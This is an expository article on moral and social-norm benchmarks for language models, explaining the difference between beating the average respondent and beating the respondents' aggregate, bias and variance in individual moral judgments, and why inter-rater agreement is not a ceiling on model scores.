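# Beating the average respondent and beating the respondents' aggregate in moral benchmarks

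## What it means to beat one respondent and to beat all of them together

A moral benchmark is a set of questions about right and wrong, or about proper conduct, with an answer key that researchers use to score a computer model's answers. Moral questions have no source of correct answers that everyone accepts, so benchmark builders usually collect answers from a number of respondents (also called raters or annotators). They then combine these into one answer per question, called the aggregate, which is most often the mean rating or the majority label. Language models now match some of these keys very closely, and researchers have begun to report that models outdo humans at social or moral judgment. What such a report means depends on which humans the researchers had in mind and whether they scored those humans individually or together.

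In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios that each paired a behaviour with a situation, such as reading in church or crying on a bus. The 555 participants, all in the United States, had each rated fifty scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and its estimates were closer to the survey mean than any participant's ratings were.

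It is tempting to conclude that the model understands American manners better than Americans do. But the yardstick here is the Americans' own mean. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post on the study, is explicit about this: good performance means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. The result therefore places the model nearer to the centre of the group than the group's members are, one by one. Whether the model knows anything that the 555 participants together do not is a separate matter, and the survey mean cannot settle it. (The participants also gave their own ratings while the model estimated an average; a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, compares models with estimates from 320 people on the same scenarios.)

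### Five comparisons

"Better than humans" can refer to at least five comparisons, and one model may win some of them and lose the rest.

The least demanding comparison sets the model against a randomly drawn respondent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) defines the "average" annotator by picking one of the K annotators uniformly at random and taking that person's label. The average annotator's accuracy is then the mean of the K individual accuracies, which may not match any actual person's accuracy. Research on the wisdom of crowds uses a similar reference point. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) measure a crowd's wisdom as the expected difference between an individual's error and the crowd's. They also allow for draws that favour skilled individuals, so who counts as "a typical person" depends somewhat on how the individual is drawn.

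Beating the best respondent means beating every respondent individually, as GPT-4.5 did in the norms survey. This is often a much stronger result than beating the average respondent, but being the best can mean little. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), nobody meaningfully counts as the best unless people differ enough in performance, and on very easy or very hard tasks they don't. Among hundreds of people who each answer fifty questions, someone will also come close to the answer key partly by luck. A model that beats the best individual may still lose to the group, because members' errors in different directions can cancel out and leave the mean of their answers almost correct.

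Researchers can also compare a model with a panel of k, a group of stated size between one respondent and all of them, whose answers they combine. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, simulate panels of growing size from the available labels and score each panel as they would score a model. They use these scores to find the model's rater equivalence, which is roughly the smallest panel whose combined answers score as well as the model. A model may match a panel of two and still score below a panel of five. A poor rule for combining the answers lowers the panel's score and so makes the model look better by comparison.

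Many published human baselines combine several people's answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) documents this for SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, where "human performance" is a majority vote of four annotators on one reading task and of five on another task. A model that scores below such a baseline may still outscore most of the individual annotators.

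The full aggregate combines the answers of every respondent in the benchmark. A reader who is told that a model has surpassed "human moral judgment" probably imagines that it beat this aggregate.

An independent standard is a correct answer determined by something other than the respondents' answers. Resnick and colleagues give the examples of a biopsy, which eventually shows whether the radiologists were right, and of a forecast, which is settled by the event. Against such a standard, a model, a single respondent and the whole group can all be wrong, and any of them can be the most accurate. Xu and colleagues call the correct answer the oracle label and study the case where nobody can observe it.

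No benchmark resolves the dispute over whether moral questions have an independent standard. Resnick and colleagues show how the same task can be seen either way. When raters disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing", one moderator may hold that the platform's policy fixes one right answer and that some raters missed it. Another may hold that a post which 60 percent of raters find dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing, and that there is no further fact to miss. On the first view, a model could be "more accurate than all the respondents together", though perhaps no one could check. On the second view, it is hard to say what that phrase would mean.

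### The average respondent and the average of the respondents

"The average respondent" means a typical individual, whose score is the mean of everyone's scores. "The average of the respondents" means a set of answers, one per question, which has its own score and may not resemble any individual's answers.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a price-guessing experiment that shows how much harder it can be to beat the respondents' aggregate than to beat the average respondent. The true price was $69. Individual guesses missed it by $45 on average, some too high and some too low, while the average of all the guesses missed it by $1. A contestant who missed by $10 would have done much better than the average respondent but much worse than the average of all the guesses.

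In symbols, let x₁ to x_K be the answers of K respondents to one question and y the answer in the key. Then:

- error of the average respondent = (|x₁ − y| + … + |x_K − y|) / K
- error of the average of the respondents = |(x₁ + … + x_K) / K − y|

Suppose two people rate some behaviour at 2 and 7, and a model rates it at 5.5. If the key is the mean of the two people's ratings, 4.5, each person is off by 2.5 and the model by 1. The model therefore beats both the average respondent and the best respondent, but it doesn't beat the mean of the two ratings, which has no error because it is the key. Now suppose an independent standard puts the right answer at 6. The two people are off by 4 and 1, their mean by 1.5, and the model by 0.5, so the model beats both people and their mean. The answers are the same in both cases, but the model does better than the humans together only under the second key.

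### Where the answer key comes from

The majority label is the simplest way to turn several answers into one. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, asked five crowd workers which of two actions was less ethical: telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library, or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five chose the library, so that became the label. A three-to-two vote for the library would have produced the same label. When a question has more than two options, researchers often use the most common answer. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) do this with fifty annotators per item in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, and concede that it overlooks the variation among annotators. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses the majority of three annotators "as a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

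A mean rating keeps more of the information when people answer on a scale. In the survey by Strimling and colleagues, kissing at the movies has a mean rating of 4.57. The participants answered in whole numbers, so the closest any of them could come to the mean was 5, which is 0.43 away. The model could answer to two decimals, so it could have given 4.57 exactly.

A benchmark can also keep the full distribution of answers. Lourie and colleagues do this for anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one anecdote, a man closed his door on a salesperson with a quick "not interested". All seven forum members who gave a verdict said the other party was in the wrong. The answer key records those seven votes and zeros for the remaining verdicts (that the author, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or that more information was needed), and a model must predict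 what share of people would choose each verdict. The best possible predictor under this approach has information about how people answer on average but not about which individuals the researchers asked. The paper likens this predictor to "ensembling infinite humans together".

The last kind of answer key is a label from an author or expert. The ETHICS dataset, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), comes close to this. For the short items on commonsense morality, crowd workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not, so each label starts as the writer's intention. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.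 This filter makes the key more like an aggregate, because the majority of the relabellers should match it on almost every remaining scenario. The longer scenarios come from Reddit, and their labels come directly from votes. The researchers required at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement.

An answer key set purely by experts would resemble an example in Resnick and colleagues, where a single professor's marks are the reference and students who grade one another's work form the panel. The students' aggregate can differ from the professor's marks, and a model can agree with those marks more often than the aggregate does. This shows better judgment only if the professor is right.

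### How researchers score the answers

Four measures recur in this literature. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answers and the key. Squared error averages the squares of those distances, so one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer matches the key exactly. Correlation measures how closely the answers rise and fall with the key across questions, regardless of their distance from it.

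The choice of metric can change who wins. Galarnyk and colleagues object to using accuracy on ordered options because, when the key is B, it treats A and E as equally wrong, although A is one step away and E is three. Correlation has the opposite problem, because a model that rated every scenario exactly two points too high would correlate perfectly with the key without ever matching it. Strimling and colleagues found a milder case, in which one model led on correlation and another on mean absolute error.

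### Why no model can exceed an aggregate key

If the key is the respondents' aggregate, the aggregate gets a perfect score, with zero mean absolute error and squared error, 100 percent accuracy and a correlation of 1. A model can at best tie with it, and only by giving the same answers (or, under correlation, answers that differ from them only by a constant shift or stretch). No result on such a benchmark can therefore show that a model is better than the respondents taken together. This follows from how the researchers built the key, so it holds for any model and whatever the truth about morality may be.

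A model also can't beat the respondents' tally when the answer key is a distribution. If the score is the distance between the predicted and the recorded shares, the tally has a distance of zero. For subjective questions, Resnick and colleagues recommend leaving the labels uncombined and scoring the model against one respondent at a time. The majority label then no longer gets 100 percent, but a model still can't beat it, because no other single answer to a question can agree with more of the respondents.

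The benchmark's answer for kissing at the movies, 4.57, is the mean of one sample, and a second group's mean would probably differ from it a little. A model might come closer to 4.57 than the second group does. It would then have beaten a group's aggregate, but only at predicting the first group's mean. A model's estimate might also be closer than 4.57 to what the whole American population would say, but the benchmark could not show this because it counts every departure from 4.57 as an error.

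The same applies, and matters more, when a departure is toward the truth. Resnick and colleagues describe a task that has right answers, where the human labels are correct on 90 percent of the items. A classifier that is always right scores 90 percent against those labels, but so can one that is right only 80 percent of the time. If the second classifier repeats all ten human errors on a hundred items and adds ten of its own, it still matches ninety labels. A third classifier that reproduced the human labels, errors included, would score 100 percent.

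Xu and colleagues complain that many benchmarks confound accuracy against the correct answer and agreement with the human aggregate. They offer a way to draw conclusions about correctness from agreement, but it requires assumptions about how the annotators' and the model's labels relate to the unobserved correct answer. Even under those assumptions, their method can only certify that a model outperforms the average annotator, meaning one drawn at random.

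## Bias and variance in individual moral judgments

A person's rating of a behaviour usually differs from the average rating. Statisticians typically explain the difference by treating the rating as a measurement and splitting it into parts with different causes. They can then work out how far a typical person's rating will be from an aggregate key, and separate the part of that distance that is plainly error from the part that may be honest disagreement.

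### The parts of a rating

Take a survey that asks how appropriate it is to use a phone at a family dinner, on a scale from 0 to 9. One person's rating x is the sum of four terms:

x = μ + L + v + e

- μ is the population mean for the item, the average of the ratings that everyone in the population would give.
- L is the person's general leniency, the amount by which she rates things in general above or below other people.
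- v is her stable view of this particular item, over and above her leniency.
- e is momentary noise, which would come out differently if she answered again next week without having changed her mind.

Suppose the population's mean rating for using a phone at the table is 5. A respondent who is lenient about most things (plus 1) but finds phones at the table rude (minus 3), and who answers in a good mood (plus 1), gives it a 4.

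In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a closely related model for the labels that annotators give to training data. They start from a true value and add the error that an item causes in annotators generally, each annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue. For subjective tasks, they also add each annotator's interpretation of the item. In the simpler model above, μ includes the true value, if there is one, and any error that the whole population shares. This shared error is the bias, which averaging does not remove.

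Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein have their own names for the other terms, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) summarises for cancer doctors. They call consistent differences between judges "level noise" and differences in how judges handle specific cases "pattern noise". Pattern noise includes "occasion noise", which comes from passing factors such as time pressure.

The expected distance from the mean follows in a few steps. The rating misses μ by L + v + e. Squaring this gives L² + v² + e² and three cross products, 2Lv, 2Le and 2ve. Each term averages zero over the population, and if the terms are also uncorrelated with one another, the cross products average zero too. What remains is

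expected (x − μ)² = Var(L) + Var(v) + Var(e)

This sum is the average respondent's squared error when the answer key is the population mean, μ. A model that answers m has a squared error of (m − μ)², so it beats the average respondent whenever that error is smaller than the variance of people's ratings.

In the survey of everyday norms by Strimling and colleagues, each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the median standard error of a scenario's mean was 0.32. Multiplying by the square root of 40 gives a typical standard deviation of about 2 points, or a variance of about 4. A model could therefore miss every mean by nearly 2 points on a ten-point scale and still match a typical participant on squared error. GPT-4.5 did much better, missing by 0.68 points on average.

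For one person, the expected squared error across many items is L², plus the average of her v², plus the variance of her noise. Her error is zero only if she is exactly as lenient as everyone else, has no view of her own about any item, and always answers consistently. Someone with firm and unusual convictions will therefore score badly however carefully she answers.

### Which parts are error

Momentary noise is the easiest part of an individual's moral judgment to call error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If a person condemns an act on Monday and accepts it on Thursday without having learned anything new, one of her answers is wrong even by her own standards.

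The dispute is over whether a person's stable view v counts as error. Chew and colleagues distinguish a "global" ground truth, one correct label for everybody, from "individual" ground truths that differ between annotators. Under a global truth, two people with opposite stable views cannot both be right, so v is error for at least one of them. If truths are individual, v is part of what the survey is meant to measure. Resnick and colleagues, whose example of the "dehumanizing" post raises the same dispute, call the second view the subjective model and treat every label under it as valid and free of noise. They mention liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political content. This version of the subjective model goes too far for moral ratings, because people contradict their own ratings as well as each other's.

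Strimling and colleagues argue that participants share a standard, because a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than a report of a norm the rater perceives. Each participant is then in effect estimating the same quantity. If so, a departure from the mean is mostly a mistake, and it is fair to rank people by how far they depart from it. The premise is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for praying audibly on a bus, where a participant may know what most people think and disagree with them. It seems weaker still for questions of moral principle, because someone who believes that eating meat is wrong does not offer that answer as an estimate of the majority's.

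Leniency is also ambiguous, because a person who gives high ratings may be more tolerant than others or may simply favour the upper end of the scale. For that reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* excludes leniency from its estimate of personal taste and counts only the differences between people that vary from item to item. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) makes the related point that apparent noise in a group of experts assessing research may come from steady differences in their severity or in the scientific qualities they value.

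Chew and colleagues tried to find out from data which kind of truth a task has. They used 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers took the consensus as the truth, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they took each annotator's later verdict on their own label as the truth, almost none of the variation in errors was between items, and much of it was between annotators. Annotators rejected their own labels somewhat less often on the ambiguous items, so they tended to stand by answers that others disputed.

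Four annotators are a small sample for estimating how annotators differ, and the task was not a moral one. Chew and colleagues also concede that stable patterns of agreement can come from a shared rule of thumb or the same training. Statistics can show that a disagreement persists, but whether both sides are justified in their answers depends on the subject matter.

### How much of the variance is momentary

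One round of answers cannot separate v from e, because a stable opinion and a passing whim look the same in a single rating. Researchers separate them by asking the same people the same question again. On the second occasion each person's L and v return while e is new. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated and equally large, the correlation across people between their first and second ratings of one item is

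r = (Var(L) + Var(v)) / (Var(L) + Var(v) + Var(e))

so that 1 − r is the momentary share of the variance.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated whether the agent should do it on a seven-point scale, then rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66 overall and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 for single dilemmas. On the model above, about a third of the variance was momentary. About 49 percent of the ratings changed, by almost two points on average, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

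Some of those people might have changed their ratings because they had thought the matter over, and such changes would not be noise. The researchers checked this with a third round, which 262 of the participants completed, and analyzed the 241 who passed an attention check. Reasoned changes of mind ought to last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. About 16 percent of participants reported that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the changes. The correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.74, which puts the momentary share closer to a quarter. Memory may have raised both correlations, since a person who remembers last week's answer can repeat it without judging the case again.

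Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that responses to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the items of two general questionnaires about morality, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. Earlier studies of one of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, reported test-retest correlations between 0.46 and 0.82, but these were for scores that combine several items, and combining items makes scores more stable.

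The noise is much greater on some items than on others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals made the same choice at least 99 percent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they made their usual choice only 86 to 88 percent of the time. People were least consistent when a model of their own priorities rated the two patients similarly, and they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. This suggests that the inconsistency came more from hard decisions than from careless clicking.

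The published figures suggest that momentary variance is roughly 40 to 45 percent of the total on the three controversial pairs, somewhat more than in the dilemma study. This estimate uses the formula p(1 − p), which gives the variance of a yes-or-no answer that a fraction p of people give. Applied to one person's repeated choices, the same formula gives that person's momentary variance. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on every repeated pair.

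Neither estimate divides the stable remainder between general leniency and views of particular items. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of first impressions, shows how to isolate the second by correlating ratings over many faces, which removes the effect of a rater's general leniency. Ratings of how dominant a face looks correlated 0.62 with the same rater's earlier ratings but only 0.37 with other raters' ratings. The gap of 0.25 is a rough measure of stable private taste. For how masculine or feminine a face looks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for private taste.

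If the share of variance due to momentary noise in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first two rounds holds for moral ratings more widely, carelessness and mood explain only a modest part of why individuals' ratings differ from the mean. Removing all of that noise would cut the variance by a third and the typical distance from the mean by about a fifth, leaving only the stable disagreement between people.

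### Why the average beats its average member

Taking a mean cancels stable disagreement and momentary noise alike, provided that they fall on both sides. Let x₁ to x_K be the answers of K people to one question, c their mean, and y the answer in the key. Each person's error splits in two:

x_i − y = (x_i − c) + (c − y)

Square both sides and average over the K people. The cross product contains the average of (x_i − c), which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Therefore

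average of (x_i − y)² = average of (x_i − c)² + (c − y)²

and, rearranged,

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this result for committees of neural networks, with optional weights on the members, and called the variance "ambiguity". The social scientist Scott Page popularized it as the diversity prediction theorem, which he states in *Diversity Bonuses* (2016) as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity".

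The identity holds for any group of people, whether or not they are competent or independent, and for any number y. Since a variance is never negative, the mean never has a larger squared error than its average member, and it has a smaller one whenever at least two people differ. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a philosophy blog post, explains that the mean's advantage holds for every strictly convex measure of distance, roughly those that penalise large misses more than proportionally. Absolute distance, which Strimling and colleagues used, is convex but not strictly convex. Under it, the mean's error is still never larger than the average member's, but the two are equal if everybody errs in the same direction.

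Krogh and Vedelsby also noticed that one can compute the variance without knowing the true answer y. If the answers to a question have a variance of 4, their average squared error is at least 4, whatever y is. A small variance doesn't imply a small error, because people who agree can all be wrong together, and then the mean is hardly better than the individual answers.

Under the formula, more disagreement reduces the crowd's error only if the average individual error rises by less than the variance. Krogh and Vedelsby write, "We want the networks to disagree!", but add the condition that individual errors must not rise. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects to political uses of the theorem partly because ability and diversity play unequal roles in it. If five people answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 when the truth is 7, the variance and the crowd's squared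 error are both 4. If the first person moves from 2 to 0, the variance rises to 7.04, but the average individual squared error rises by more, from 8 to 12.8, so the crowd's squared error grows to 5.76.

*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, which is that people treat the identity as a reason to defer to the majority. The identity compares the crowd with its average member, and a given person may have good reason to think she is not average. In the example, the person who answered 6 has a squared error of 1 and would be less accurate if she adopted the crowd's 5.

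### Five ratings and two answer keys

When the benchmark uses the crowd's mean c as its key y, the crowd's error is zero and the average individual error equals the variance. The same five ratings, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, have a mean of 5. If a model answers 5.5, the squared errors can be compared under two keys, the crowd's mean of 5 and an independent standard that puts the right answer at 7.

| Answer | Squared error, key = 5 | Squared error, standard = 7 |
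|---|---|---|
| Person answering 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Person answering 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Person answering 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Person answering 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Person answering 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Average of the five errors | 4 | 8 |
| The crowd's mean, 5 | 0 | 4 |
| The model, 5.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Both columns obey the identity, with 4 − 4 = 0 against the key and 8 − 4 = 4 against the standard. In the second column, the individuals' average error of 8 consists of 4 from their shared bias, since their mean is 2 too low, and 4 from their spread around that mean.

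The model beats the average respondent under either answer key. It loses to the respondents' aggregate under the first key, with an error of 0.25 against 0, but beats it under the second, with an error of 2.25 against 4.

The individuals' rankings also change. The person who answered 8 shares last place on the first key and first place on the second, while the person who answered 5 goes from a perfect score to the middle of the group. Scoring against an aggregate key therefore identifies the people with the most typical judgment, who also have the best judgment only if the mean is already close to right.

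Adding people reduces the part of the crowd's error that comes from spread, though more slowly if their errors are correlated, but it doesn't reduce the bias. A thousand people drawn from the same population as these five would still average about 5. A benchmark that used their mean as its answer key would look more precise, but the key would still be about 2 points from the standard.

### Yes-or-no questions

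Suppose that 70 percent of people call an act wrong and 30 percent do not. Two randomly chosen people will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A program that always answers "wrong" will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. If answers are scored against the majority label, the program gets 100 percent and the average respondent gets 70 percent.

A program can beat the average respondent without moral insight if it knows which of two answers is more common. Suppose a share p of people give the majority answer, and the program always gives it too. When both try to match another random person's answer, the program's lead over a random person is (1 − p)(2p − 1). This lead is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three-quarters of them agree. When answers are scored against the majority label instead,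 the lead is 1 − p, so it grows as the split approaches even.

One of the kidney cases in the study by Boerstler and colleagues comes close to this. Patient A would gain five years of life and had waited seven years for a transplant. Patient B would gain ten years, had waited three, and had two elderly dependents. Participants chose patient A 71.9 percent of the time. Two choices picked at random therefore agree about 60 percent of the time, and a program that always picked patient A would match about 72 percent of choices. But two choices by the same participant agree a little over 80 percent of the time. The program therefore predicts a participant's choice better than another participant's choice does, but worse than the participant's own earlier choice does.

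Majority votes lack the guarantee that means have under squared error. If the act in the first example is permissible, the majority label is wrong and scores zero, while the average respondent scores 30 percent because 30 percent of respondents dissented. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* extends bias and variance to right-or-wrong scoring, where the simple subtraction no longer works. Variation among people lowers their average accuracy when the majority is right and raises it when the majority is wrong. If the benchmark uses the majority label as its key, the majority is right by definition and every dissenting answer is marked wrong.

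### Decimals and repeated answers

Participants lose some accuracy because they answer in whole numbers but are scored against a mean with decimals. If the means are spread evenly between whole numbers, even a participant who judged every mean perfectly would miss by an average of 0.25 per item from rounding.

Strimling and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rounding the models' answers. GPT-4.5's average error rose from 0.68 to 0.75, and it then beat 553 of the 555 participants instead of all of them. For the three other models they tested, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of participants beaten fell by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. So decimals explain why GPT-4.5 beat the last two participants, but not why the models generally did better than people.

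The models have another advantage, which rounding does not remove. The researchers queried each model five times per scenario and averaged the answers, whereas each participant rated a scenario once. Averaging five answers cuts momentary variance to a fifth. If a third of a person's variance is momentary, as in the dilemma study, averaging five of her answers would reduce her expected squared distance from the mean by about 27 percent. The gap would narrow, but the larger part, which comes from stable disagreement, would remain.

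### Leaving a respondent out of the mean

Including a respondent's own answer in the key pulls the key towards her. With n respondents, her distance from the full mean is (n − 1)/n times her distance from the mean of the others. In the five-person example, the person who answered 8 is 3 points from the mean of all five but 3.75 from the mean of the other four. When each person is scored against only the mean of the others, the average squared error rises from 4 to 6.25.

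Researchers call this leave-one-out scoring. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* uses a version called "mean-minus-1" to measure how similar viewers' tastes are, and some viewers' ratings of dance clips correlated negatively with the group's. Strimling and colleagues score participants by their distance from the group average, and their main text does not mention excluding each participant's own rating. With about 40 ratings per scenario, including that rating shortens a participant's distance by only 2.5 percent. Excluding it would have made the participants' scores slightly worse and the models' lead slightly larger.

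Counting an annotator's own label toward the answer key inflates that annotator's score, and with small panels the effect can be large. If three annotators label every item by tossing a coin and their majority becomes the key, all three match it a quarter of the time and two of the three match it otherwise. The average annotator therefore scores 75 percent against a key that contains no information, while a model that also tosses a coin scores 50 percent. For a fair comparison, a benchmark should score the model and each annotator against the same labels, leaving out that annotator's own.

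## Inter-rater agreement and the ceiling on a score

When two people label the same items, researchers usually report how often they agree, a figure called inter-rater agreement. This figure is lower than the highest score that any predictor can be expected to reach against a given answer key, and a fairly ordinary model can score between the two. Many researchers have mistakenly treated inter-rater agreement as the ceiling on a machine's score, which would make it remarkable for a model to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

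### The belief that agreement is the limit

The belief that inter-rater agreement sets an upper limit on a machine's score was widespread in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to analyse text. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that assert it, some by prominent researchers. None of the six cites a source, and Boguslav and Cohen and a professional literature search service both looked for one without success.

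Some of the quoted statements call agreement an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. Gale, Church and Yarowsky made the more cautious claim that unreliable human judgments limit our ability to measure performance. That is true, since a noisy answer key makes it hard to tell a good system from a better one, but it doesn't imply that the limit equals the rate at which two people agree.

An early example comes from noun-phrase chunking, the task of marking the simple noun phrases in a sentence. For *Rule Writing or Annotation* (2000), Ngai and Yarowsky had seven computer science students mark newspaper sentences and trained a separate program on each student's labels. They then had each student mark 100 test sentences and scored the results against the Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. The students' F1 scores, which combine the share of marked phrases that are correct with the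 share of correct phrases that the student marked, ranged from 83.86 to 92.92 out of 100. Ngai and Yarowsky called each student's score effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that student's labels, and the programs came close to the scores of the students who trained them.

Here the supposed limit is a person's agreement with the answer key, not with another person. It isn't strict, because a program may not repeat a student's mistakes that fit no pattern, though it will probably learn the ones the student makes consistently.

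In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made it their main hypothesis that agreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can score. They studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, each labelled negative, neutral or positive. Annotators labelled about 15 percent of the tweets twice, which let the researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the English tweets, the annotators' agreement was 0.613 and the classifier reached 0.516. On the Polish tweets, the classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 examples, at 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. The researchers took this plateau as a sign that the classifier was approaching its limit.

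Their tables contain counterexamples. The classifier is ahead in five of the eleven datasets that have both an agreement figure and a classifier score, although two of the leads are smaller than 0.01. The clearest is German, where the classifier scored 0.425 and the annotators 0.344, a gap well outside the margins of error. The lead on a joint Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian dataset is weaker evidence because the agreement figure comes only from Serbian tweets, while a single, more consistent annotator labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian ones.

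Mozetič and colleagues responded that agreement below 0.4 is too low to estimate the limit, and that researchers should instead look for the cause of the disagreement. In the German data, two annotators with very different levels of consistency had labelled over 90 percent of the tweets. Their advice is sensible for data quality, but it excludes the cases most likely to refute the hypothesis. It doesn't exclude the tweets about Dow Jones stocks, where the classifier also scored slightly higher than the annotators' agreement, 0.475 to 0.438, though the margins of error overlap.

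### Systems that pass it

Boguslav and Cohen also searched for systems that had outperformed inter-annotator agreement. They found six papers that reported 20 such systems, for tasks that included recognising medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in real trials. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. In one project on the timing of events in clinical records, an adjudicator made the final decision on the labels, and a few systems scored even higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator.

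These cases refute the claim that agreement is always the limit. They don't show how often systems pass it, because Boguslav and Cohen selected the papers for containing such systems. Their argument that the results are not just noise is weak. It relies on a rank correlation of 0.81 between system scores and agreement across the 20 systems, but the selection itself produces some correlation. For example, where agreement is 0.90, a system must score between 0.90 and 1 to be included.

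The comparison also often mixes two measures. Researchers tend to report annotator agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and system performance as F1, which does not. Boguslav and Cohen note that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark the exact boundaries of a term in a text. That reasoning doesn't apply to tasks with a few fixed categories.

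Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and scoring them and the model on the same measure. In their simplest set-up, each item is a number x drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two annotators independently label it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so an item with x = 1 gets a positive label 73 percent of the time. The researchers train a logistic regression model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and compare its answers with both annotators' labels on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' score against each other was 0.58.

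The model does better because it always gives the label to which it assigns the higher probability, while an annotator sometimes gives the other one. A lapse by either of two annotators usually makes them disagree, but when the model is compared with an annotator, only the annotator can lapse. The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labeling the same items twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than that person's first and second labels agree.

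Richie and colleagues then tested 54 variations, with 400 runs of each. They gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, made them more or less consistent, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. In half the variations, they also made the model answer as erratically as the annotators. The model still came out ahead in 46 variations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. In all eight variations where it lost, the model lacked the hidden variable, and in seven of them it also answered erratically.

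The proportion of wins depends on the settings the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often real models exceed inter-rater agreement. In the simulations, the main condition for exceeding it is that the model has most of the information people use. Richie and colleagues suspect that older systems lacked this information, and that this helped the belief that agreement is a ceiling to survive. Most systems scored below agreement and did better on tasks where people agreed more, as they would if agreement were a ceiling. A language model that reads the same short scenario as the respondents probably meets the condition much better than older systems did.

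### The reliability of the answer key

A model's score is limited by how accurately the key records the quantity the model is meant to predict. For ratings, the relevant measure is reliability, the share of variance across items that comes from real differences between their population means.

Suppose that every rater rates every item. A person's general leniency then shifts all her ratings equally and has no effect on correlations. Let T be the variance of the population means across items, and V the variance that stable views and momentary noise add to one person's ratings. The reliability of one rater is

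r₁ = T / (T + V)

This is also the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen raters. Averaging k raters divides V by k, and substituting V/k for V gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

r_k = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) also distinguishes the reliability of one rater from that of averaged ratings. Measures for single raters often underestimate how stable averaged ratings are.

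If two raters on a benchmark correlate at only 0.30 and the key is the mean of 40 raters, the key's reliability is 40 × 0.30 / (1 + 39 × 0.30) = 12 / 12.7 = 0.945. The mean is therefore reliable even though the individual raters are not.

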